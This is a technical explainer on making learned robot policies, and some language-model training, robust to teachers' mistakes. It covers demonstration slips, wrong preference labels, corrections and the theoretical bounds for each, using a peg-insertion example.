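# Making learned robot policies robust to a teacher's occasional mistakes

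## How robots learn from people and what counts as a mistake

Robots can learn a task from people instead of from hand-written rules. A person shows the robot what to do, compares samples of its behaviour, or steps in when it goes wrong, and a learning algorithm turns those signals into a controller. Engineers use these methods for tasks that people can perform or judge more easily than they can specify. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017), an article for general readers, introduces the subject with ALVINN, an early example from the late 1980s. ALVINN was a neural network that learned from recorded human driving to turn images of the road into steering angles. The main weakness of these methods is that people press the wrong button, lose concentration or misjudge what they see, and an algorithm that copies them faithfully copies their mistakes too.

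### The peg task

One test roboticists use is to have a robot arm push a peg into a hole only slightly wider than the peg. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, describe a simulated competition in which an arm had to insert letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 mm of clearance, the hardest of five tasks.

At each step the arm receives an observation, such as a camera image and its joint angles, and makes a small movement, called an action. The policy is the rule that picks the action from the observation. Theorists write s for the state of the world, a for an action and π(a | s) for the probability that policy π picks a in state s. One attempt lasts a set number of steps, called the horizon H. Each step earns a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the attempt. If the reward is 1 on the step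 when the peg seats and 0 on every other step, a successful attempt has a return of 1 and a failed one has a return of 0. The policy's average return, written J(π), is then its success rate.

In practice the robot often has no access to this reward. It learns instead from the signals of a teacher, who is a person or, in many experiments, a program standing in for one.

### Demonstrations

The teacher can perform the task through the robot, by guiding the arm by hand or steering it with a joystick. Each demonstration leaves a string of pairs: the state, and the action the teacher took there. Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. With n pairs and a policy whose adjustable weights are θ, training minimises

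L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Each term in the formula is small when the policy gives high probability to the action the teacher chose, whether the teacher meant that action or slipped. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write the recorded action as a = a⋆ + ε, where a⋆ is the action the teacher intended and ε is an error whose distribution may vary with the state. Behaviour cloning trains the robot to imitate the policy the teacher carried out, although the goal is to learn the policy the teacher intended.

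How much this hurts depends on ε. Many systems use squared distance as the loss, and the best prediction is then the average recorded action in each state, which equals a⋆ plus the average error. Errors that scatter evenly around zero wash out as data accumulate. Errors that lean one way stay in the policy however many demonstrations the teacher gives. (Even scattered errors can carry the arm into different states, and over a long task that has a cost of its own.)

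Some errors come more from the device than from the person. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared teaching by hand guidance, joystick and gesture. Picking up a peg went well with all three, but wrapping a cable around a fixture took an average of 61 seconds with a joystick and 74 with gestures. Joystick users had to break one motion into separate shifts and rotations and think about which button to press. Hand tracking was unstable for gesture users.

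### Preference labels

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip in each pair was better. Each answer is a preference label. In the peg task, one clip might show the peg sliding in and the other might show it scraping along the rim.

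From the labels the algorithm trains a reward model, a network that scores each step. Write R(A) for the sum of its scores over clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two such sums into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for clip A gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs, with y = 1 where the teacher chose A and y = 0 where the teacher chose B:

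L = −Σ ( y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A) )

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for such methods, describes the procedure as a loop of two steps. First, the robot practises, and reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward) adjusts its policy to maximise the reward model's scores. Then the teacher labels clips of this behaviour, the labels update the reward model, and the loop repeats. A wrong label therefore distorts the scores, and further practice shifts the policy towards behaviour that the scores overrate.

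The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some mistakes, since it gives both answers similar probabilities when two clips are nearly equal in quality. But it treats a wrong answer on an obvious pair as very unlikely. If clip A's score is 5 higher than clip B's and the teacher presses the key for B, that label adds about 5.0 to the loss, and the penalty keeps growing with the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people err at some constant rate however clear the choice. The same label then adds about 2.9, and no label can add more than 3.0. This protection is sensible and easy to add, but it depends on the error rate being constant.

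### Corrections while the robot acts

Even with a perfect teacher, a policy trained only on demonstrations can also reach situations that no demonstration covers. ALVINN's human drivers kept to the middle of the road, so when the network let the car drift towards the edge, it had no example of how to get back. Similarly, a peg-inserting arm that comes down 6 mm to one side has no example of what to do next, because the teacher never pressed a peg against the board.

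*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with a policy trained on demonstrations. The robot runs that policy, and the teacher labels each state the robot reached with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the old data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In early rounds the teacher may control the robot part of the time, to keep it from spending its attempts in states a better policy would never visit.

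DAgger requires a person to say what the robot should do without feeling the result. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer well only with feedback from the machine, and that sharing control with a half-trained policy feels like a lag in the steering and degrades the labels. In its version, the teacher watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble, which is called an intervention, and hands control back once it is safe. After the initial demonstrations, only the teacher's own steps enter the dataset. The robot can also ask for help, an arrangement that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists alongside expert queries and human takeovers. Its success depends on how well the robot can estimate whether it needs help.

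### Four kinds of mistake

A mistake here is a signal that departs from what the teacher intended or would endorse on reflection. The kind of mistake matters at least as much as how often people make them, because a method that handles one kind can fail on another.

Random slips are equally likely whatever the teacher is looking at. For example, a tremor might nudge the joystick, or a finger might hit the wrong key in one comparison out of twenty. The usual model for preference labels is uniform flips, in which every label has the same chance of being reversed. One of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* reverses 10% of its answers this way. For demonstrations, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a clean expert who never errs and a noisy expert whom the learner observes. At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean one with probability 1 −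 η and otherwise draws an action from another distribution.

Structured mistakes depend on what the teacher is showing or comparing. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a teacher by a function N(A, B), the probability that the teacher reverses the label on clips A and B. If N is constant, every label is equally likely to be flipped. In one of their alternatives, N rises as the clips become more alike. They also give the example of a detail too small for the teacher to notice. In the peg task, the gripper may hide the last few millimetres, so that a partly inserted peg looks fully inserted.

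The distribution of a teacher's errors affects what the reward model learns. Suppose a teacher gives 1,000 labels and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about nine in ten labels are correct for each kind of comparison. If instead all 100 fall among the 150 comparisons that depend on whether the peg is fully seated, two thirds of those labels are wrong. The reward model then learns to prefer the half-seated peg, and the overall accuracy of 90% does not reveal the problem.

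Lasting bias comes more from the teacher than from the situation. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) models teachers who habitually correct too much or too little, and too early or too late. A teacher who always stands to the left of the board might place every peg 3 mm too far right, and more demonstrations from the same spot would only reinforce the error. Demonstrations by a colleague standing elsewhere might expose it. A record of how the teacher's past corrections differed from the right ones might also expose it, if the habit carries over from task to task, as Schrum and colleagues assume.

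In deliberate corruption, an attacker chooses which signals to alter, perhaps knowing how the learning algorithm works, so the errors follow no probability distribution. The attacker might demonstrate correct peg insertions except when a red sticker is on the board, and then ram the arm into the rim. Or the attacker might reverse only the labels that teach the arm to press gently. Researchers usually assume a limit on how much the attacker can change and work out the worst result within that limit. A method that tolerates many random mistakes may still fail when an attacker chooses a few.

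Some teacher behavior trains a robot badly without being a mistake in this sense. The scripted teacher in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* almost always succeeded, but it held each seated peg still for 10 to 15 steps before opening the gripper. The robot's policy had no memory, so after predicting "hold" for an image of a seated peg, it received the same image and predicted "hold" again. One such network failed all 240 of its attempts, typically while gripping a peg that was already in place. The pause was harmless for the teacher, so checking the teacher's success rate would not have revealed it.

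### Differences of taste

Two teachers can also disagree without either being wrong. One may tilt the peg to the left before inserting it and the other to the right. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, gives the example of drivers who follow different strategies in identical conditions. Corrections can differ from a robot's policy for the same reason. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that at the moments when people had taken over, the robot's final policy preferred different actions from theirs, with higher estimated value. They attribute this mainly to alternative solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, because the people and the final policy both succeeded often. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from success rates and did not ask the participants.

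In practice, a teacher's input counts as a mistake if the teacher would want to take it back after seeing the recording. An algorithm usually can't check this because it has only the conflicting data, and it can go wrong in two ways. If it averages a left tilt and a right tilt, the peg goes in straight and may hit the rim. If it discards the rarer habit as noise, it may lose a good technique or, where labels express how gentle or fast a robot should be, ignore the wishes of a minority. Sagheb and Losey avoid the problem by restricting their method to teachers who share one intent.

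### What "acceptable" can mean

The literature judges the resulting policy by different standards, and a result under one of them says little about the others.

The most demanding standard for average performance is that the robot do about as well as the clean expert, whom it has never observed. Sriraman and colleagues define regret as J(π⋆) − J(π), the average return of the clean expert minus that of the learned policy, and ask how much data it takes to make this small. A more modest standard is that the robot do no worse than the teacher did, mistakes included. Behaviour cloning roughly aims for this, since it imitates the teacher as recorded.

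Neither standard rules out an occasional disaster. That requires a floor, a level of performance below which no attempt may fall, or may fall only with some tiny stated probability. Suppose the clean expert seats 98% of pegs, the teacher 90% and the robot 93%. The robot has beaten its teacher and is five points short of the clean expert. Whether it is acceptable in a factory may depend on something neither comparison measures, such as whether its failures drop the peg or crack the board. Even safety-minded studies tend to report averages. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, scored their driving policies by collisions and road departures per metre. These rates are informative, but they don't set a floor.

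### The teacher's mistakes and the robot's drift

The word "robust" also covers two different problems in this field. One is the teacher's mistakes, and the other is the drift seen in ALVINN, in which the robot's own small errors carry it into states it wasn't trained on. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) is a well-known method for addressing drift, but a title like *Noise Injection for Robust Imitation Learning* can lead readers to think it addresses both.

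*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) disturbs the robot on purpose while the teacher is demonstrating, so that the teacher has to show how to recover. The algorithm collects a first batch of demonstrations, trains a provisional policy and measures how its actions differ from the teacher's. It then shapes the disturbances to resemble those differences, scales them to a guess at the final policy's error, and collects more data. Four people taught a Toyota robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle, with 40 demonstrations for each method. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning. Policies trained with a larger disturbance succeeded 72% of the time, possibly because the people found it too hard to work against.

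A teacher's mistake and a DART disturbance differ in what the dataset records. When a teacher slips, the arm executes a⋆ + ε and the dataset records that same action. Under DART, the arm executes a⋆ plus a disturbance but the dataset records a⋆, so the label is right even though the state is unusual. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) stresses the same point in its theory of noise injection. It proves that a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations can stop errors from growing exponentially over a task, if the system is smooth and the expert reliably recovers from small pushes. The expert in this theory makes no mistakes. If a teacher aims every peg 3 mm too far right, training with disturbances will produce an arm that recovers from a push but still aims 3 mm too far right.

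Even on the problem it was designed to solve, DART offers no gain where the robot can copy the teacher perfectly from ample data. Its analysis also assumes that the disturbances leave the teacher's behaviour unchanged, which Laskey and colleagues concede may not hold for people. A tired teacher, for example, could well make more mistakes when working against the disturbances.

The peg competition shows how much reducing drift can help even when the teacher makes hardly any errors. The scripted teacher grasped each peg exactly where it planned to, but the robot grasped a few millimetres off and ended up pressing the peg 6 to 13 mm away from the slot. The team made the teacher vary its grasp, make some misaligned descents on purpose and recover from them, pause less, and take over when the robot got stuck. Successes rose from 13 to 71 out of 80 simulated attempts. The team made several changes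 together, including some early ones to the network, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but none of the gain came from correcting wrong labels.

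## What can be proved about learning from mistaken demonstrations

Theorists ask how many demonstrations a learner needs before its average return comes close to a mistake-free expert's. Even for a teacher who never errs, researchers needed from 2010 to 2024 to reach a satisfactory answer. That answer is the baseline for measuring how much a teacher's mistakes harm learning.

### Compounding error with a flawless teacher

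Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at every step, and never gets back on course after its first wrong action. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the arithmetic, which they credit to Ross and Bagnell. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it forfeits the reward of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

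Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

With a reward of 1 per step and ε = 0.001, the policy loses about 4.9 of a possible 100 on a 100-step task and about 19 of a possible 200 on a 200-step task. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss, an effect researchers call compounding error.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in error in general. In a world with |S| states and attempts lasting H steps, behaviour cloning from N demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most about |S|H²/N, and for every learner there is some task on which it falls short by about that much. This lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert while acting, as in DAgger. In a state it has never visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess, and in the worst case a wrong guess ruins the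 rest of the attempt. An accurate simulator reduces the exponent on H from 2 to 3/2 when the expert is deterministic.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the dependence on H need not be explicit. Take n demonstrations by a clean expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. If behaviour cloning uses the log loss, the formula L(θ) from the previous section, then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall is at most a constant times

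R · log(|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the largest possible return over a whole attempt. In the peg task R is 1 however many steps the attempt takes.

Summed over a whole demonstration, this loss is the negative logarithm of the demonstration's probability, apart from a term for how the world responds, which is the same for every policy. Minimising the loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The proof can then treat each whole demonstration as one observation, so it doesn't have to add up errors step by step.

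The two results are consistent. Rajaraman and colleagues allowed a reward of up to 1 at every step, which makes R equal to H. They also let the policy differ completely from one step to the next, which makes log |Π| grow in proportion to H. The product of the two therefore grows as H² again. Both papers also found that, in the worst case, questioning a flawless expert gives no advantage over recording one. In practice, however, interactive methods often do better.

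### What recordings leave out when the teacher slips

Sriraman and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2024 result, offer the teacher's mistakes as an explanation. In symbols, the noisy expert from the previous section acts according to

π⋆_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π⋆(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

where π⋆ is the clean expert, η the chance of a slip and ν the distribution of the slips.

This is a model of random slips. ν may depend on the state, so slips near the board could all be to the left, but the chance of a slip is the same everywhere, and one slip doesn't make the next more likely. The model doesn't cover deliberate corruption. An attacker allowed to alter 1% of the steps in a set of 100-step demonstrations could alter the last step of every one.

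A peg task can illustrate the paper's worst case. The arm must follow a path of 100 steps. Each of the first 99 steps has one right action, and any wrong action drops the peg irretrievably into a gap. On step 100 the arm must either push or twist. The learner has two candidate policies that differ only in this last choice.

One demonstration by a clean expert would show whether to push or twist. A noisy expert with η = 0.1 reaches step 100 with probability 0.9^99, or about once in 34,000 demonstrations. All the other demonstrations end in the gap and are equally likely under both candidates, so they contain no information about which is correct. In general, a noisy expert's demonstration reaches the late states of a clean attempt with a probability of only about (1 − η)^H.

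The formal theorem measures the gap between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance D between the attempts they produce. D is 0 if the two policies produce every attempt with the same probability, and 1 if no attempt could come from both. When the clean expert is deterministic, the learner's shortfall in return is at most 4R times D. For a learner with n recorded demonstrations, the bound is, up to a constant,

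D ≤ (1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π| / δ) / n

The last factor is the same as in the clean case. The middle factor accounts for the slips, and for H = 100 it is about 8 at η = 0.02 and about 46,000 at η = 0.1. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H.

The number κ limits how well noise can hide a rare but deliberate action. If all the candidates are deterministic, κ is 1. But suppose one candidate twists the peg 1% of the time where the clean expert never does, and slips often produce twists too. Telling the two apart then takes about 10,000 observations, compared with about 100 without the slips. If κ has no upper limit, the guaranteed distance shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times the data.

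The expected number of slips per demonstration, ηH, matters most. The middle factor is a little under 3 at one slip per demonstration, which most projects could handle, but 46,000 at ten. A slip rate that does little harm on a short task can therefore make a long one unlearnable from recordings, at least in the worst case.

The learner in this theorem is also better informed than a real one. It knows η and ν, and it compares the data with a noisy version of each candidate policy. Plain behaviour cloning makes no such correction and reproduces the slips along with the task. (A later section covers practical attempts at correction.)

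### Asking about the robot's own states

The interactive setting works as in DAgger, except that the expert answering the robot's queries is noisy. When the expert slips, the robot gets a wrong answer but does not carry it out, so the slip does not change which state comes next.

On the path with the gap, five attempts in which the robot can ask the expert replace many thousands of recordings. Both candidate policies get through the first 99 steps, so the robot reaches step 100 on every attempt and can ask the expert what to do there. If slips on that step are evenly divided between pushing and twisting, the expert answers correctly 95% of the time at η = 0.1, and the majority of five answers is right about 99.9% of the time.

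The general theorem compares two sets of answers in the states the learner visits: those of the noisy expert, and those that a noisy version of the learner's own policy would give. Write D_ask for the distance between them. Then, up to a constant,

D ≤ (1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−2 · D_ask

The exponent no longer contains H. The table compares the two factors for a task of 100 steps.

| Chance of a slip per step (η) | Demonstrations without any slip | Factor for recordings, (1 − η)^−102 | Factor for interaction, (1 − η)^−2 |
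|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 13% | 7.9 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 190 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 46,000 | 1.23 |

The last column is easy to misread, because it multiplies D_ask and the learner still has to make D_ask small. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). NAIL keeps a weight on every candidate policy. In each round the robot makes one attempt with the weighted mixture of candidates, and the noisy expert gives an answer for every state along the way. The algorithm then raises the weight of the candidates whose noisy versions make those answers probable. After n rounds it returns the mixture from a round picked at random, which satisfies, on average and up to a constant,

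D ≤ (H / (1 − η)) · √(log |Π| / n)

This bound contains H and shrinks only with the square root of n, so the number of attempts needed grows with H². That is far better than exponential growth on a long task but can be worse on a short one. For a target distance of 0.05 with κ = 1, H = 100 and η = 0.02, NAIL's guarantee requires over a thousand times as many attempts as the guarantee for recordings. If η rises to 0.1, the two requirements are within a factor of five. If H also rises to 200, the guarantee for recordings requires over a thousand times as many attempts as NAIL's. These are guarantees, not measured performance, but they do not support the claim that interaction is always better when a teacher errs.

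Some dependence on H is unavoidable in general, because there is a task on which every interactive method needs a number of attempts proportional to H. When κ is small, testing candidates against one another and eliminating the losers removes this dependence, but the number of attempts then grows with |Π| itself instead of its logarithm. That rules the method out for neural networks, which have an astronomical number of possible settings.

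### When nobody knows the noise

A real teacher does not come with a known slip rate. This creates a problem that more data cannot solve.

Suppose that a teacher, with the peg at the mouth of the hole, pushes 80% of the time and twists 20% of the time. The clean expert might always push, in which case every twist is a slip and the mistake rate η is 0.2. Or the clean expert might push with probability 8/9 and twist with probability 1/9, while η is 0.1 and every slip is a twist. This also gives 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 for pushing. A third possibility is that the teacher makes no mistakes and likes to vary. All three accounts predict the same data, whether the learner studies recordings or asks questions, so the data can't identify the clean policy without an outside assumption. Sriraman and colleagues give a general version of this example, which shows why differences of taste are hard to separate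 from mistakes.

Suppose the clean expert is deterministic, slips happen with probability at most α, and no single wrong action accounts for more than a share ρ of the slips. In each state, the clean action then appears at least 1 − α of the time, and any particular wrong action appears at most αρ of the time. If α(1 + ρ) < 1, the clean action is always the most common one.

Under these assumptions a second algorithm, NAILGUN, works without knowing η or ν. It also keeps a weight on every candidate, but the robot always takes the action with the most total weight behind it. Whenever a candidate's choice matches the noisy expert's answer, NAILGUN multiplies its weight by a fixed number greater than 1. The average distance after n rounds is, up to a constant, at most

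log |Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² · n)

The bound does not depend on H, the number of steps in the task. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the noise multiplies the number of attempts by only about 1.4, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. The proof bounds the number of attempts on which the robot departs from the clean expert at least once. On each such attempt, the candidates that caused the departure lose weight relative to the clean policy by a constant factor on average, however long the attempt was. The total weight of the wrong candidates can shrink by that factor only a limited number of times before the clean policy outvotes them, so the number of bad attempts is limited too.

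This is the strongest positive result in the paper. Its assumptions hold for a teacher who usually does the right thing and sometimes presses the wrong button, but not for one who always aims 3 mm too far right, because the most common action is then wrong and NAILGUN would learn it. The assumptions also fit tremor poorly. A trembling hand alters every action slightly, so with continuous joystick movements the exact clean action may never occur. The theorems cover a finite set of candidate policies. According to the paper, standard arguments should extend them to infinite sets, but that would not make the assumptions fit tremor.

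### Asking only when unsure

NAIL and NAILGUN query the teacher about every state of every attempt, so 1,000 attempts of 100 steps require 100,000 answers. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues had already studied a learner that queries the teacher less often.

Their teacher model is more flexible in that the probability of a right answer may vary from state to state. It therefore covers some structured mistakes, as long as the right answer remains the most probable. They call the difference in probability between the most probable answer and the second most probable the margin. A driver has a large margin on a familiar road but may have almost none in an emergency.

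They too show that learning from recordings can be infeasible. In their example, the robot moves through a tree, turning left or right H times. Only one of the 2^H end points has the higher reward, and the teacher chooses the correct turn with probability 3/4. The proposition gives the number of demonstrations needed as about 2^H, but the proof supports a smaller number. The teacher follows the whole correct path with probability (3/4)^H, so a learner can expect to see it after about (4/3)^H demonstrations. For 20 turns, that is about 315 instead of a million. The smaller number still grows exponentially, reaching about 3 trillion for 100 turns.

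Their interactive algorithm, RAVIOLI, keeps a model of how likely the teacher is to give each answer in each state. When it reaches a state, it takes all the models that fit the teacher's past answers nearly as well as the current one and measures how much their predictions for that state differ. If the differences are too small to change which action looks best, it acts without querying the teacher. Otherwise, it queries the teacher and updates the model with the answer.

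The guarantee bounds the total reward lost over all the attempts made during training, so early failures count, whereas Sriraman and colleagues judge only the final policy. It depends on the teacher's margin only in states that the clean policy would visit, so it holds even if the teacher is unreliable in the unusual states that a partly trained robot reaches by mistake. A DAgger-style analysis would need the teacher to be reliable there too. The number of questions also depends on how far the candidate models can agree about past states and still disagree about a new one, and it can be large for rich families of models.

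Sekhari and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on Cart Pole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The single simulated teacher was perfect while the cart stayed within the range that a good policy uses, and answered at random outside it. The algorithm learned more slowly than DAgger but asked far fewer questions. In further tests with up to five teachers, each reliable only in its own band of cart positions, the algorithm did better than any one of them. The experimental design fits the theory closely, since the bad answers lie almost entirely in states the clean policy never reaches. The exact algorithm is impractical for models much richer than linear ones, so the experiments used an approximation with a very small neural network.

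### Tests on arithmetic and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues ran all their experiments on language models rather than robots. In the first, a small network learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7), writing down the running total after each number. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2. After its first wrong total, everything that followed was random by design. Only about 0.3% of its recorded solutions had no errors.

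Behaviour cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher but failed to learn the task from 3 million of the noisy teacher's recorded solutions. Networks trained in the manner of NAIL reached perfect accuracy with the noisy teacher. The theorem's weighting scheme would be unworkable for a neural network, so these networks instead learned by gradient descent to match the teacher's answers on their own partial solutions, always writing their most probable digit. Standard on-policy distillation also uses the teacher's answers on the student's own work, but the student picks its digits at random according to their probabilities. It failed too, because those random choices produced wrong totals, after which this teacher's answers were useless. Interaction was therefore not enough, and the student also had to avoid adding its own noise.

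The second experiment used school-level word problems from GSM-8K. The teacher was a language model with a billion parameters, and the student was a smaller model from the same family, which began at 9% accuracy. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, until it solved none of the problems and often wrote strings of random characters. Behaviour cloning and standard distillation then reduced the student's accuracy to 0%, while NAIL-style training raised it above 9%. Here interactive training also beat cloning with the normal teacher, which solved about 60% of the problems. The researchers suggest that the student was too small to copy the teacher exactly, so the result with the normal teacher is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

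The arithmetic test shows convincingly that the mechanism in the theorem can operate in a real neural network. But the researchers built the mechanism into the task by making every error final, so the test doesn't show how often errors are final in robot tasks.

### Tasks that forgive a slip

The exponential penalty comes from slips that take the teacher off the clean path permanently. On many robot tasks, the teacher recovers from most slips. For example, a teacher who nudges the arm the wrong way in mid-air steers it back and goes on to demonstrate the later stages of the task. The demonstration then also includes a recovery, which the learned policy can use when it drifts.

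A small change to the example with the gap shows how much this matters. If the teacher's slip rate η stays at 0.1, but only one slip in twenty drops the peg and the teacher can undo the others at once, the chance of reaching step 100 rises from 1 in 34,000 to 0.995^99, or 61%.

The teacher's success rate therefore roughly indicates whether the penalty applies. A teacher who completes 90% of their 100-step demonstrations makes an unrecoverable slip on only about 0.1% of steps, and entering that rate in the formula for recordings gives a factor of about 1.1. By this estimate, the catastrophic figures don't apply to tasks that teachers usually complete. The estimate is optimistic because a teacher can slip, recover and finish by a different route, and such a demonstration succeeds without showing the states of a clean attempt. The estimate also ignores the wrong actions, which remain in the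 data as bad examples even when the teacher recovers.

Sriraman and colleagues varied the number of terms in their unforgiving arithmetic task from 3 to 31 and the slip rate from 0 to 0.2. Even in this task, a little noise sometimes made behaviour cloning learn faster or better than it did from clean data. They compare this effect to that of the deliberate disturbances in DART. The benefit disappeared with more noise and longer sums, as the theory predicts.

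Mistakes are much harder to recover from in tasks that involve cutting, pouring, gluing or breaking things. The same is true of starting a screw in its thread, where one bad turn may ruin the hole. In the peg task, the consequences depend on the mistake. A slip on the approach wastes a second, a peg jammed against the rim may take several tries to free, and a peg dropped off the table ends the demonstration. No experiment in this group of papers measures how recoverable mistakes are in real robot tasks. It is sensible to assume that this varies between the stages of a single task, and that the worst cases occur mostly around contact and release.

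The step-by-step model of slips is also crude for a physical robot. A robot controlled ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, and a half-second lapse of attention spoils five steps in a row. Counting those as five independent slips exaggerates how many demonstrations contain a slip. Long lapses may still do more damage than isolated slips, because they give the arm time to travel. Unlike an independent slip, a persistent error also affects both where the arm is now and what the teacher does next, and behaviour cloning may learn a connection between the two that the teacher never intended.

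The theorems leave out some drawbacks of interaction. They use the same η for recorded demonstrations and for answers about the robot's states, although people may well answer less accurately when they can't feel the machine respond. (Studies of people correcting robots come later.) Interaction should also help most on tasks where a mistake can't be undone, and on those tasks a half-trained robot will drop or break things while it learns. NAIL's guarantee counts an attempt that causes such damage as one round, like any other.

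## What can be proved about wrong preference labels

A wrong preference label does less damage than a slip during a demonstration, because it spoils only one comparison, while a slip can take the arm off the path and leave the later steps of the task out of the recording. Random label mistakes therefore multiply the amount of data a learner needs by a factor that depends on the error rate but not on the length of the task. Mistakes chosen by an attacker are worse, because they can cause a loss that no amount of data removes.

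### How uniform flips distort the labels

Suppose that a mistake-free teacher would prefer clip A to clip B with probability p, and that slips reverse each label with probability ε. A recorded label can favour A in two ways. Either the teacher preferred A and the label survived, or the teacher preferred B and a slip reversed it. The two probabilities add up to

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

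*ROPO* (2024) derives the same formula for language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. Even with unlimited data, standard training reproduces the distorted probability instead of p.

If each label is flipped with probability ε, the probability that a clip is labelled as preferred changes from p to ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so every preference's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor. At ε = 0.1, a preference of 90% becomes 82% and one of 60% becomes 58%. The better clip still wins most of its comparisons if ε is below one half, but at one half the labels contain no information.

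The clips keep their order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. In the Bradley-Terry model, a clip that wins with probability P scores ln(P / (1 − P)) higher than its rival. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 and a true gap of 4 to 2.05. No gap can exceed 2.2, even when one clip is obviously better.

This uneven shrinking can change which policy looks best. Say a failed peg insertion scores 0, a slow insertion 1 and a fast, clean one 4, and the teacher compares each kind of success with a failure. A policy that always inserts slowly averages 1, while one that inserts fast on 30% of attempts and fails on the rest averages 1.2. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the learned averages are 0.78 for the slow policy and 0.61 for the fast one, so the slow policy looks better. Every pair of clips is still in the right order, but a policy's average return also depends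 on how far apart the scores are.

### How many more labels flips require

The extra cost comes from telling a weakened preference apart from chance. With n labels on one pair, the share favouring A fluctuates with a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). To be reasonably sure that A is better, the learner needs the excess over one half to be about two standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 1 / ((1 − 2ε)² (p − ½)²)

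Flips therefore multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table shows the result for a teacher who, without flips, would prefer A 75% of the time.

| Error rate (ε) | Recorded share favouring A | Labels needed | Multiple of the clean number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 16 | 1 |
| 10% | 70% | 25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 65% | 44 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 6 |
| 40% | 55% | 400 | 25 |

Outvoting wrong labels takes few extra labels when 10% are wrong and very many when 40% are. For clear-cut pairs, the multiples are larger than in the table, because a single label would be enough if none were flipped. With 10% of labels flipped, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. Reaching the same reliability with 40% flipped takes nearly 90 labels.

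A reward model does not need many labels on every pair, since it pools evidence across pairs that have features in common. The same factor appears in that setting too. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider a language model with d adjustable parameters and a dataset of n labels, each flipped with probability ε. They prove that a corrected version of DPO falls short of the best policy by at most the order of

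(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

To keep this bound fixed, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof assumes a simple policy in which only the last layer of the network learns, and training data that cover the relevant features well. It also assumes that labels flip independently. A person who misjudges a pair because the gripper hides the peg will probably misjudge it again, so asking the same question 25 times would not help.

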